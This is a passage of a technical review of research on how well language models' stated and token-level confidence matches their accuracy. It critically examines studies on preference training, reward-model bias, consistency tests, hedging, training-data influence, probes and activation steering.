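For four open models described as trained on preferences, the probabilities they gave to the answer letters had ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201. After each model was fine-tuned on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letters, the ECEs fell to between 0.024 and 0.065 on new questions from the same tests, and accuracy rose slightly. Calibration also improved on a science test that was not used in the fine-tuning.

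This shows that calibration on multiple-choice questions is easy to restore, but it is weak evidence about why calibration got worse. Training a model on thousands of questions with correct answers would probably improve its letter probabilities whatever had made them too high. Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but they chose the four models for their notably poor calibration and passed over the official Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters partly because its calibration was decent. The details of training evidently affect how well calibrated a model is. Their experiments also don't cover stated confidence. Preference collapse could explain why a model keeps choosing the same figure, but not why that figure is 95% rather than 50%.

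One way to test these explanations is to find the stage of training at which calibration gets worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned to imitate good responses, and one that then went through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It measures calibration over the meanings of answers, similar to how Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers by meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

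The paper attributes this to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. A loss is *proper* if a model minimises its expected value by giving the true probabilities. Next-token prediction and imitation use proper losses, but DPO does not. This explanation agrees with the example of answers A and B, although the evidence here comes from a single family of models.

### Imitation can also do damage

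Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that a proper loss isn't enough to keep a model calibrated. They fine-tuned three base models on two collections of instructions and responses, OpenHermes and Tulu 3, with no preference training, and tested them on translations of MMLU in 42 languages. These are the models' calibration errors for answer probabilities.

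| ECE, 42 languages | Base | OpenHermes | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

Without smoothing, a correction described below, imitation training raised the calibration error in all six cases. The rise was small for Mistral, the base model also used in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, so the two papers' results may not conflict. On a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options, Mistral's calibration improved slightly, while that of the other two models got worse.

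The effect extended to languages absent from the tuning data. In Yoruba, accuracy stayed the same but confidence rose. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training text and the test. A proper loss rewards calibrated probabilities on the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee them on other kinds of questions or in other languages. They also cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which can harm calibration on unfamiliar material.

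Calibration was easier for the base models than it sounds, because they got only 33% to 43% of these questions right, when guessing would get 25%, and they spread their probability widely. The entropy of the small Gemma's answers was 1.79 bits, close to the 2 bits of an even split between four options. After tuning on OpenHermes, the model concentrated its probability much more, with entropy falling to 0.95 bits, but its accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%.

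The last two columns of the table show the effect of *label smoothing*. Ordinary training treats the actual next token as having a probability of 1. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is about 0.9 and the remainder is split evenly among all the other tokens, so training no longer rewards complete certainty. This kept calibration close to that of the base models and hardly changed accuracy on this test. Instruction tuning therefore need not make a model overconfident, at least when the model learns by imitation and its confidence is measured from answer probabilities.

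### Reward models that prefer confident replies

A more direct explanation for high stated confidence is that reward models give it higher scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a standard benchmark. They made two copies of a single response, one ending with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models they examined consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the response. When they gave the preferred response a low confidence and the rejected one a high confidence, the models picked the rejected response much more often than before.

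This shows a bias in the reward, but not yet that the bias reaches the trained model. To find out, Leng and colleagues started from versions of Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B) that had learned by imitation only, and trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning. In the plain version, none of the 20,480 training prompts had the added request for a confidence score. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. A third version used the same prompts as the second but with a corrected reward model. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, each with a high confidence $h$ and a low confidence $l$, the correction minimises

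$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c, h) - r(x, y_c, l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_r, l) - r(x, y_r, h)\big)$$

The reward model thus learns to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3 when it answered without reasoning first.

| ECE of stated confidence | Imitation only | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence requests | The same, corrected reward |
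|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO makes calibration worse, but in these results it lowers calibration error on four of the six tests, seemingly because accuracy rose more than confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. On TruthfulQA, this gives an average confidence of 87% before PPO and 89% afterwards, while accuracy rose from 41% to 47%. The same calculation gives a small rise in confidence on every test. So reinforcement learning raised the model's stated confidence, as Leng and colleagues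 claim, but didn't consistently make it more overconfident.

The second version supports the explanation much better. When the training prompts asked for confidence, which let the biased reward act on the stated figures directly, the error was higher than before PPO on five of the six tests. The implied average confidence was about 99% or 100% on all six. The AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the stated figures were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Correcting the reward model while keeping the same prompts reduced the error on every test, so the prompts alone can't be responsible for the higher error. In Mistral, the error rose by less on average in the second version, but the corrected reward model reduced it by about as much as in Llama 3.

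How far this applies to commercial models depends on how often their training prompts include requests for confidence and on which answers their reward models score highly, which developers seldom disclose. The bias also can't fully explain the overconfidence, because most of the base models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results already gave percentages that were far too high, although no reward model had influenced them. They may have learned this from text in which people who state a confidence usually state a high one.

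### Grading that rewards guessing

A third explanation concerns the benchmarks that developers use to judge their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, zero. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. If a wrong answer instead scored −1, guessing would earn $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, and abstaining would be better whenever $p$ was below 50%.

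Grading that counts only right answers is a good reason to expect models to answer questions they should decline, even if the people who rate responses have no bias. It explains inflated confidence figures less well. Under such grading, a model that adds "60%" to its answer scores the same as one that adds "99%" to the same answer. Developers therefore have no reason to correct a stated confidence that is too high, but the grading doesn't push the figure up either. The Brier score would penalise the second model more for a wrong answer, with a penalty of 0.98 against 0.36 for the first.

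## Consistency tests: changing the wording, the answer and the sample

Tests of calibration and discrimination compare a model's confidence with an answer key. Researchers have also begun to compare it with the model's other outputs, which requires no key. If a stated confidence of 75% is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, it should pass three tests. It should stay the same when someone rewords the request for it, because the wording has no bearing on whether the answer is right. It should change when the answer is replaced by one with a different meaning, because rival answers are seldom equally likely. And it should be consistent with how much the model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same question, so a model that gives five different answers in five attempts shouldn't state 95% for each.

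A well-calibrated model can fail all three consistency tests. Suppose a model is asked equal numbers of geography and history questions, and gets 80% of the geography questions and 40% of the history questions right. It states 80% for every geography answer and 40% for every history answer when asked "How confident are you?", but 60% for every answer when asked for "the probability that your answer is correct". The ECE is 0 with either wording, and the AUROC is a reasonable 0.71 with the first.

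Rewording the request changes the model's stated confidence in a geography answer by 20 points. Its stated confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia is 80%, and it would have been 80% for Sydney too. The figure is also 80% whether the model names the same city on every attempt or a different one each time. The stated confidence depends on the subject and the wording of the request, not on the particular answer.

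Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulate a simpler case. They assign each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty and generate ten answers to it, each with a probability of being right that depends on the difficulty. A rule that states this probability for every answer to the question, right or wrong, has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. They call such a rule uninformative in practice. That seems too harsh, since a user could rely on it to decide which questions to look up, though not to choose between two answers to the same question.

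### Rewording the request and swapping the answer

To measure the effect of wording, Xia and colleagues estimate confidence in the same answer with several prompts that mean the same thing. If $c_{ij}$ is the confidence in answer *i* with prompt *j*, then

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Std}_j(c_{ij})$$

A robustness of 0.90 means that the confidence in an answer has an average standard deviation of ten percentage points across the prompts.

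To measure the effect of the answer, they sample ten answers to each question and have GPT-4o group them by meaning. *Stability* uses the same formula as robustness, but for the confidences within the largest group, where only the phrasing differs. *Sensitivity* compares the largest group $A_i$ with the smallest group $B_i$:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| \Delta(A_i, B_i) - \Delta(A_i, A_i) \big|$$

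where $\Delta$ is the average gap in confidence between a member of one group and a member of the other. Suppose that a model states 90% for "Canberra", 80% for "It's Canberra" and 30% for "Sydney". The average gap between the groups is 0.55. Within the Canberra group it is 0.05, because the formula also counts each answer's gap of zero with itself. The sensitivity is therefore 0.50. A model that favoured Sydney by the same margin would get the same score, so sensitivity doesn't show whether confidence moves in the right direction.

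The study covers nine instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, all of which have newer successors. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. Xia and colleagues compared stated confidence with the length-adjusted token probability of the answer, with P(True), and with two methods trained on graded answers. The first, *Platt scaling*, fits two numbers that rescale the token probability. The second uses a small, separate classifier to predict from the question and answer whether the answer is right. The table gives averages over the nine models.

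| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.382 | 0.629 |
| Token probability | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Platt scaling | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.766 |
| Separate classifier | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.754 |
| Random numbers | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.337 | 0.489 |

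Stated confidence has the lowest robustness of the five methods. Its robustness scores range from 0.949 for the largest Qwen2.5 to 0.751 for an OLMo model with seven billion parameters, which is barely better than random numbers. GPT-4o scores 0.945, but its confidence in one answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95% across the prompts. Models can also be consistently confident in a wrong answer. When a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model named the wrong winner of a season of *Dancing with the Stars*, it stated 80% to 100% confidence every time, although the token probability of its answer never rose above 13%.

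But the comparison tests stated confidence more severely than the other methods. For stated confidence, the seven prompts varied the request for confidence itself by changing the number scale, asking for a "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", or having the model pick a phrase from a list. For the other methods, Xia and colleagues varied only the instruction to answer, using ten similar wordings such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer". When they tested stated confidence with those ten wordings, its robustness rose to 0.968, ahead of token probability and P(True). P(True)'s score may be too high, because they didn't reword the separate prompt it needs. Some of the spread in stated confidence also comes from converting phrases to numbers. The strongest phrase on the list counts as 95%, so a model that states 100% when asked for a number can't be perfectly consistent.

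The ownership effect is another way models fail the rewording test, because moving an answer to a different turn of the conversation changes their confidence in it.

Stated confidence does worse when the answer changes. It is less sensitive to the change than random numbers are, since those differ from one answer to the next. When asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, the Mistral model gave answers including drama, rock and reggae, and stated at least 85% confidence in each. Those three figures add up to at least 255%. A model that states 95% for everything is perfectly stable, so the high stability of stated confidence means little.

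These measures also depend on how much of the scale a method uses. If every confidence were moved to a tenth of its current distance from 50%, stated confidence would have a robustness of 0.990 and a sensitivity of 0.0065, but the answers would still be ranked in the same order. This probably explains part of the contrast between Platt scaling and token probability. Dividing sensitivity by the average spread across the ten answer prompts removes the effect of scale. Stated confidence then scores 2.0, token probability 2.3 and P(True) 3.8, so stated confidence is still last, but the gap is much smaller.

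AUROC doesn't depend on scale either, and P(True) scores 0.774 on it, compared with 0.629 for stated confidence. Since both measures come from the same models and concern the same answers, the models' token probabilities contained information about correctness that their stated confidences left out. By Brier score, stated confidence was worse than random numbers and far worse than a constant 50%.

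### Putting the confidence in the prompt

In an earlier experiment, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) reversed the rewording test by stating a level of confidence in the prompt and looking at its effect on the answer. After a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the prompt continued with one of 50 expressions, like "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and the model completed the sentence.

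GPT-3 and GPT-4 answered questions less accurately when the prompt expressed certainty than when it expressed doubt. For the base version of GPT-3, average accuracy over four sets of questions was 40% after expressions of certainty and 47% after expressions of doubt. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". It was 63% with no added expression, so doubt didn't generally improve on a plain prompt. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which scored 79% after strong expressions and 82% after hedges.

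Much of GPT-3's gap came from phrases such as "We realize it's", which presuppose that what follows is true. On a test about capital cities, GPT-3's accuracy was 14% after this phrase and 100% after many others. But a person who writes "We realize it's" is perhaps more likely to continue with "a difficult question" than with the name of a city. Zhou and colleagues looked for the right answer in the next ten tokens, so GPT-3 may have lost some accuracy by writing something other than an answer.

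Numbers had a similar problem. GPT-3 got 57% of the TriviaQA questions right after the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". The researchers chose that figure, and GPT-3 had no way to make its answers 90% reliable on request, so this isn't overconfidence in the usual sense. It is more telling that changing 90% to 100% made the right answer less probable in 21 of 28 combinations of phrase and test. GPT-3 evidently responded to these figures as text with typical continuations, regardless of their literal meaning.

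### Comparing confidence with repeated answers

Testing the match with repeated answers requires a measure of how firmly a model expresses itself. Gal Yona and colleagues proposed one in 2024, and Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, applied it to 16 models and ten datasets. They split a response $R$ to a question $Q$ into separate assertions $A_1, \dots, A_N$. Each assertion gets a score for *decisiveness*, or how firmly the response puts it, and another for the model's *intrinsic confidence*, which they estimate from repeated answers. Both run from 0 to 1. The *faithfulness* of model $M$'s response is

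$$F_M(Q,R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big| \mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}_M(A_n) \big|$$

One of their examples is the response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." Suppose the model produces 20 more responses. All 20 support the claim that he is an American politician, while 14 give 1961 and six give another year. The intrinsic confidences are then 1 and 0.7. If "possibly" counts as a decisiveness of 0.5 and the unhedged claim counts as 1, the gaps are 0 and 0.2, and the faithfulness is 0.9.

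The calculation doesn't depend on whether Obama was born in 1961. A model that gives the same wrong year 20 times is perfectly faithful if it states that year as a fact, so users also need the model to be calibrated.

A model that answers most questions consistently could get a high average just by always sounding sure. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues average faithfulness at each level of intrinsic confidence and give every level equal weight. This solves one problem but creates another. If a model uses the same decisiveness $d$ for everything, its score is

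$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\, dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

where $v$ is the intrinsic confidence. A model that sounds certain of everything gets 0.5. A model that words every answer as a coin flip gets 0.75, although its wording conveys nothing about which answers it gives consistently.

When not told to express uncertainty, the 16 models had average scores of 0.36 to 0.54. They often expressed no uncertainty, so most scored about as well as the model that always sounds certain, or worse. Short instructions to express uncertainty helped. With the best prompt for each test, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, still below what uniform hedging could achieve. Across the datasets and prompts, average decisiveness had a statistically significant correlation with average intrinsic confidence in only two of the 16 models.

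The scores should be read with some caution. A score averaged over the full range of confidence cannot fall below 0.25, even for a model whose wording is as wrong as possible at every level. Yet several published scores are lower, including scores of zero on a hallucination test, presumably because intrinsic confidence covered only part of the range in those cases. The paper also describes the repeated answers as samples but reports obtaining them by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations. Twenty such continuations could include several rare answers that random sampling would almost never produce, which would make a consistent model look uncertain.

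Liu and colleagues then tried 12 more elaborate prompting strategies on five models and three sets of factual questions. Worked examples raised four models' scores (GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.57 to 0.62) but lowered the smaller Llama 3.1's from 0.60 to 0.55. Examples that included reasoning raised all five scores by 0.02 to 0.08. The researchers tried five to ten wordings of each strategy and reported the best, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. No strategy worked well for every combination of model and dataset.

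MetaFaith introduces a method of the same name, in which another model writes the instructions. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a master prompt and produces a system prompt, which contains instructions for the whole conversation. The most successful version describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. In tests on 14 models, it improved average scores by up to 0.24 over a basic instruction to express uncertainty, with little effect on accuracy. The researchers also tested a version with only the hedging language. The table shows the scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with a range where the two prompt-writing models gave different results.

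| Faithfulness score on PopQA | Basic instruction | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the description of self-awareness is crucial, but hedging examples alone account for between half and three-quarters of the improvement. A model could also match the best score exactly by hedging every answer equally. This doesn't prove that the models did so, and human judges preferred the MetaFaith responses in 83% of comparisons with the basic instruction. But the average score can't show whether the hedges were better placed or just more frequent. Correlating decisiveness with intrinsic confidence across individual answers would be a better test.

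### Hedges as a measure of confidence

Scores for decisiveness depend on how accurately words are converted into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected ratings for a much wider range of expressions than the short lists in earlier work. Five people rated each of 10,000 hedged answers, written by four models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then used human ratings to train a small model to convert such sentences into numbers. On new sentences, its typical error was about seven points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt.

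This accuracy partly reflects a strict filter. For each intended level of confidence, they discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average given by reliable raters, which left only 12,762 of 50,000. The remaining ratings agree much more closely than people's ratings ordinarily would. A reader may therefore take "I'm fairly sure" to mean a quite different level of confidence from the one the converter assigns.

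Tao and colleagues then compared confidence expressed in words with other methods, this time judging them against the correctness of the answers. These are the results for GPT-5-mini. "Spread of meanings" is uncertainty calculated from repeated answers grouped by meaning.

| GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | AUROC | PopQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, no instruction | 0.484 | 0.759 | 0.254 | 0.543 | 0.292 | 0.567 |
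| Words, told to hedge when unsure | 0.342 | 0.808 | 0.211 | 0.602 | 0.231 | 0.665 |
| Stated number | 0.289 | 0.808 | 0.322 | 0.739 | 0.327 | 0.791 |
| Spread of meanings | 0.260 | 0.726 | 0.133 | 0.708 | 0.112 | 0.808 |

Telling the model to hedge improved both measures on all three tests. On NQ-Open and PopQA, its words were then better calibrated than its numbers but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern on those two tests. The SimpleQA results are harder to interpret, because a refusal to answer counts as zero confidence in the AUROC but is left out of the ECE. A model that declines many questions it would get wrong can therefore have a high AUROC without using hedges well.

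Tao and colleagues contrast these results with those of Yona and colleagues, who found that a model's wording didn't match how much its repeated answers varied, whatever the prompt. Both findings can be true. A model may hedge more often on difficult questions, which makes its hedges useful for predicting mistakes, even if they don't match how much its answers vary on each question.

### The imitation argument

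One explanation for all these failures is that a model's stated confidence imitates human writing. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that training teaches a language model how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. All three are affiliated with a company, and their paper promotes a different type of model, but the argument doesn't depend on that proposal.

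Even a model that had learned how often people are right when they write "I'm 90% sure" would not have learned how often it is right when it writes the same thing. A person who writes this about the capital of Australia is reporting on their own memory. Next-token prediction trains the model to reproduce the person's figure without access to the memory behind it. The model's chance of being right depends on its own parameters, which the writer knew nothing about. A model that imitated people perfectly would therefore attach human confidence to its own answers, and that confidence would match its accuracy only as far as people and the model find the same questions hard.

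A model that imitates text should be sensitive to wording, because different phrases occur in different kinds of text. It should also have trouble distinguishing rival answers, since a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital reads much like one naming Canberra. The biases from few-shot examples are also consistent with imitation, because a model that copies the last confidence in its prompt is continuing a pattern.

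Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found some direct support in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In its posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" occur 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occur 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those who reply hedge, sometimes out of politeness. A model that learned from such text might well associate certainty with the absence of an answer. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the same posts, only three expressed complete certainty, and 44 were negative, as in "I'm not 100% sure". This may be why "100%" in a prompt did worse than "90%", though the counts show only a correlation.

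### Tracing confidence to the training text

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to identify the training text responsible for a model's stated confidence. They mainly used OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each test question, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and the model's answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the figure the model gave. If the documents about confidence had more influence, the model would seem to have learned confidence as a manner of speaking.

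They estimated influence from *gradients*. The gradient for a piece of text shows how training on it would change the model's parameters. If the gradients for a document and for the model's reply point in similar directions, training on the document should have made the reply more probable. For a document $d$ and a completed exchange $z$, consisting of the question, answer, request and stated confidence, the influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

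$$\psi(d, z) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d) \cdot \nabla \ell(z)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(d) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell(z) \rVert}$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. For each question, the researchers compared every document about the content with every document about confidence, 100 pairs in all. They then divided the number of pairs in which the content document had more influence by the number in which the confidence document did.

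| Model | Ratio | Share of pairs won by content documents | Ratio without the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo (7B) | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Only the largest model's results fit the imitation argument, and by a modest margin. Even for that model, the content documents had a higher average influence. The retrieval method also relies on shared words, so it would miss a document that discusses the right subject in different words.

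The last column of the table is a reason for more serious doubt. It gives the ratios after the researchers removed the stated confidence from the exchange, and they hardly differ from the originals. If the result is the same without the stated confidence, the method is mostly measuring influence on the question, the answer and the request, and it can't explain why a model wrote "95%" rather than "60%". Xia and colleagues instead take the similarity as a sign that the method is robust.

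Xia (2026), whose University of Vienna thesis *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* includes this study, interprets it as showing that models may copy generic markers of certainty without grounding them in relevant evidence. The results are compatible with that interpretation, but those for two of the three models suggest the opposite.

### Results that imitation doesn't explain

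A model could get an AUROC above 0.5 just by imitating how people express confidence. People sound less sure when a question is hard, and many questions that are hard for people are also hard for models, so a good imitator would state lower confidence on many of the questions it gets wrong.

Imitation of human text doesn't fully explain other results. In CalibratedMath, GPT-3 learned to express confidence with arbitrary names such as "john" and "tom", which no human text uses that way. Reinforcement learning with a biased reward model pushed Llama 3's stated confidence close to 100%, so training can change stated confidence without new text to imitate.

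Differences in stated confidence between answers to the same question are also hard to explain by tone alone. In Xia, Ulmer and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3's stated confidence had a sensitivity of 0.150, against 0.084 for random numbers, and an AUROC of 0.733. The question's difficulty can't cause these differences, so the model must have used some information about the answers themselves. That information might only be how plausible each answer would seem to a well-read person, rather than anything about the model's own reliability.

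To rule out that possibility, a researcher would need questions on which models differ. If stated confidence reflects a model's own knowledge, two models that have learned different facts should each state more confidence on the questions that only they get right, whereas if both imitate the same human writing, they should state much the same confidence. Kadavath and colleagues made this comparison with P(IK), which isn't a stated confidence, and found only a small gap. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* reports a negative result for confidence judgments that models make in reply to a prompt, which favours imitation, or at least a general sense of difficulty that models share.

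## Evidence from inside the model and from further training

A model's stated confidence may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones for two reasons. The model may contain no information about which of its answers are likely to be right, so no wording of the question can help. Or it may contain that information, but asking for a confidence fails to bring it out. P(True) often ranks answers better than stated confidence does, which favours the second explanation, but P(True) is only another output. Researchers have since looked for the information in the numbers a model computes while producing its reply, and have trained models further to see how much better their stated confidence can get.

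### Linear probes and activation steering

For every token it processes, a model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called *activations*. The model usually has a few dozen layers, each of which revises the list. The final version determines the probabilities of the next token.

A *linear probe*, like the one Lin and colleagues fitted to GPT-3's embeddings, makes a prediction $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Researchers choose the weights using questions whose results they know, then test the probe on new questions. The weights also define the direction in which a change of a given size to the activations raises the prediction most.

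*Activation steering* tests whether a direction has any effect on what the model writes. Researchers average the activations from replies with high stated confidence and subtract the average from replies with low stated confidence. They then add a multiple of the difference $v$ while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If a positive $\alpha$ raises the stated confidence and a negative $\alpha$ lowers it, the direction influences the reply, whereas a probe alone shows only a correlation.

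### Two directions nearly at right angles

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used both methods on Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen2.5 (7B) and Mistral (7B). They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded its success rate on each question. They then used a probe to predict this rate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For the base version of Qwen, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rates, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence.

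A second prompt told the model not to solve the problem, but to say how confident it was that it could. The reply is a forecast, like P(IK), rather than a rating of a particular answer. Another probe predicted this stated confidence and explained 85% of its variance on new questions. The accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance in success rates.

The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

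The angle is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two probes at right angles can still make similar predictions. The correlation between their predictions is

$$\frac{w_1^{\top} \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top} \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^{\top} \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. This equals the cosine only if the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Suppose two activations almost always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The cosine is 0, but the predictions are nearly the same.

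Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found the two sets about as far apart as random sets. But when they built the two directions by subtracting averages instead of fitting probes, the cosine between them rose to 0.26 in one layer, so the result depends partly on how one defines a direction.

When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the cosine between these averaged directions fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" because they think solving the problem disrupts the assessment. But their prompt asks for the confidence first, and they take the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the reversal seems to come from the instruction to do both tasks.

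Steering provides more direct evidence. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. A direction found on mathematics also worked on trivia, and directions from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions. The sizes of the shifts are uncertain because Llama's unsteered average on MMLU is 48.5% in one table and 18.7% in another.

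Miao and Ungar then combined the two parts. For each new question, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of success, and the program applies the amount of steering that produces that figure on average. The table shows calibration errors on mathematics problems, with SteerConf for comparison.

| ECE | Plain stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered to match the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
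| Mistral (7B) | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

The error falls by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, although the paper gives the range as 4 to 7. This is a large gain, but the steered model is in effect writing the probe's estimate, which the researchers could have printed directly. They trained the probe on many graded answers and adjusted its output using further graded questions. The experiment shows that a probe can make a good forecast from the activations and that a program can make the model write that forecast, but not that the model can produce such a forecast from its activations on its own.

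### Confidence computed before the request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for that route in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* The team, at Google DeepMind, worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They gave the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence phrases and the word "Confidence:". Activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the activations at the line break already determine the stated confidence, the model must have computed it before reading the request.

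The experiments support this account. Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also changed it, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, and the confidence stated for the second question dropped. Copying between two questions with high confidence had no such effect, so the activations carried more than the content of the other answer.

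They then blocked the connections through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of replies, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when stating its confidence. Blocking one connection leaves many other routes open, so they describe this as the dominant mechanism rather than the only one.

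The claim that the model does this automatically while answering goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. The prompt opens by introducing a question and an answer that the model "previously provided". That sentence doesn't mention confidence, but it may already encourage the model to evaluate the answer. A prompt with only the question and the answer before the line break would be a cleaner test.

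Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the stored information was just the token probability of the answer. Six summaries of the token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained another 38%. The researchers interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but a habit of giving higher figures to answers about films, for example, would also add variance that token probabilities don't explain. Stated confidence was worse than the average token log-probability at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

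### A circuit that inflates confidence

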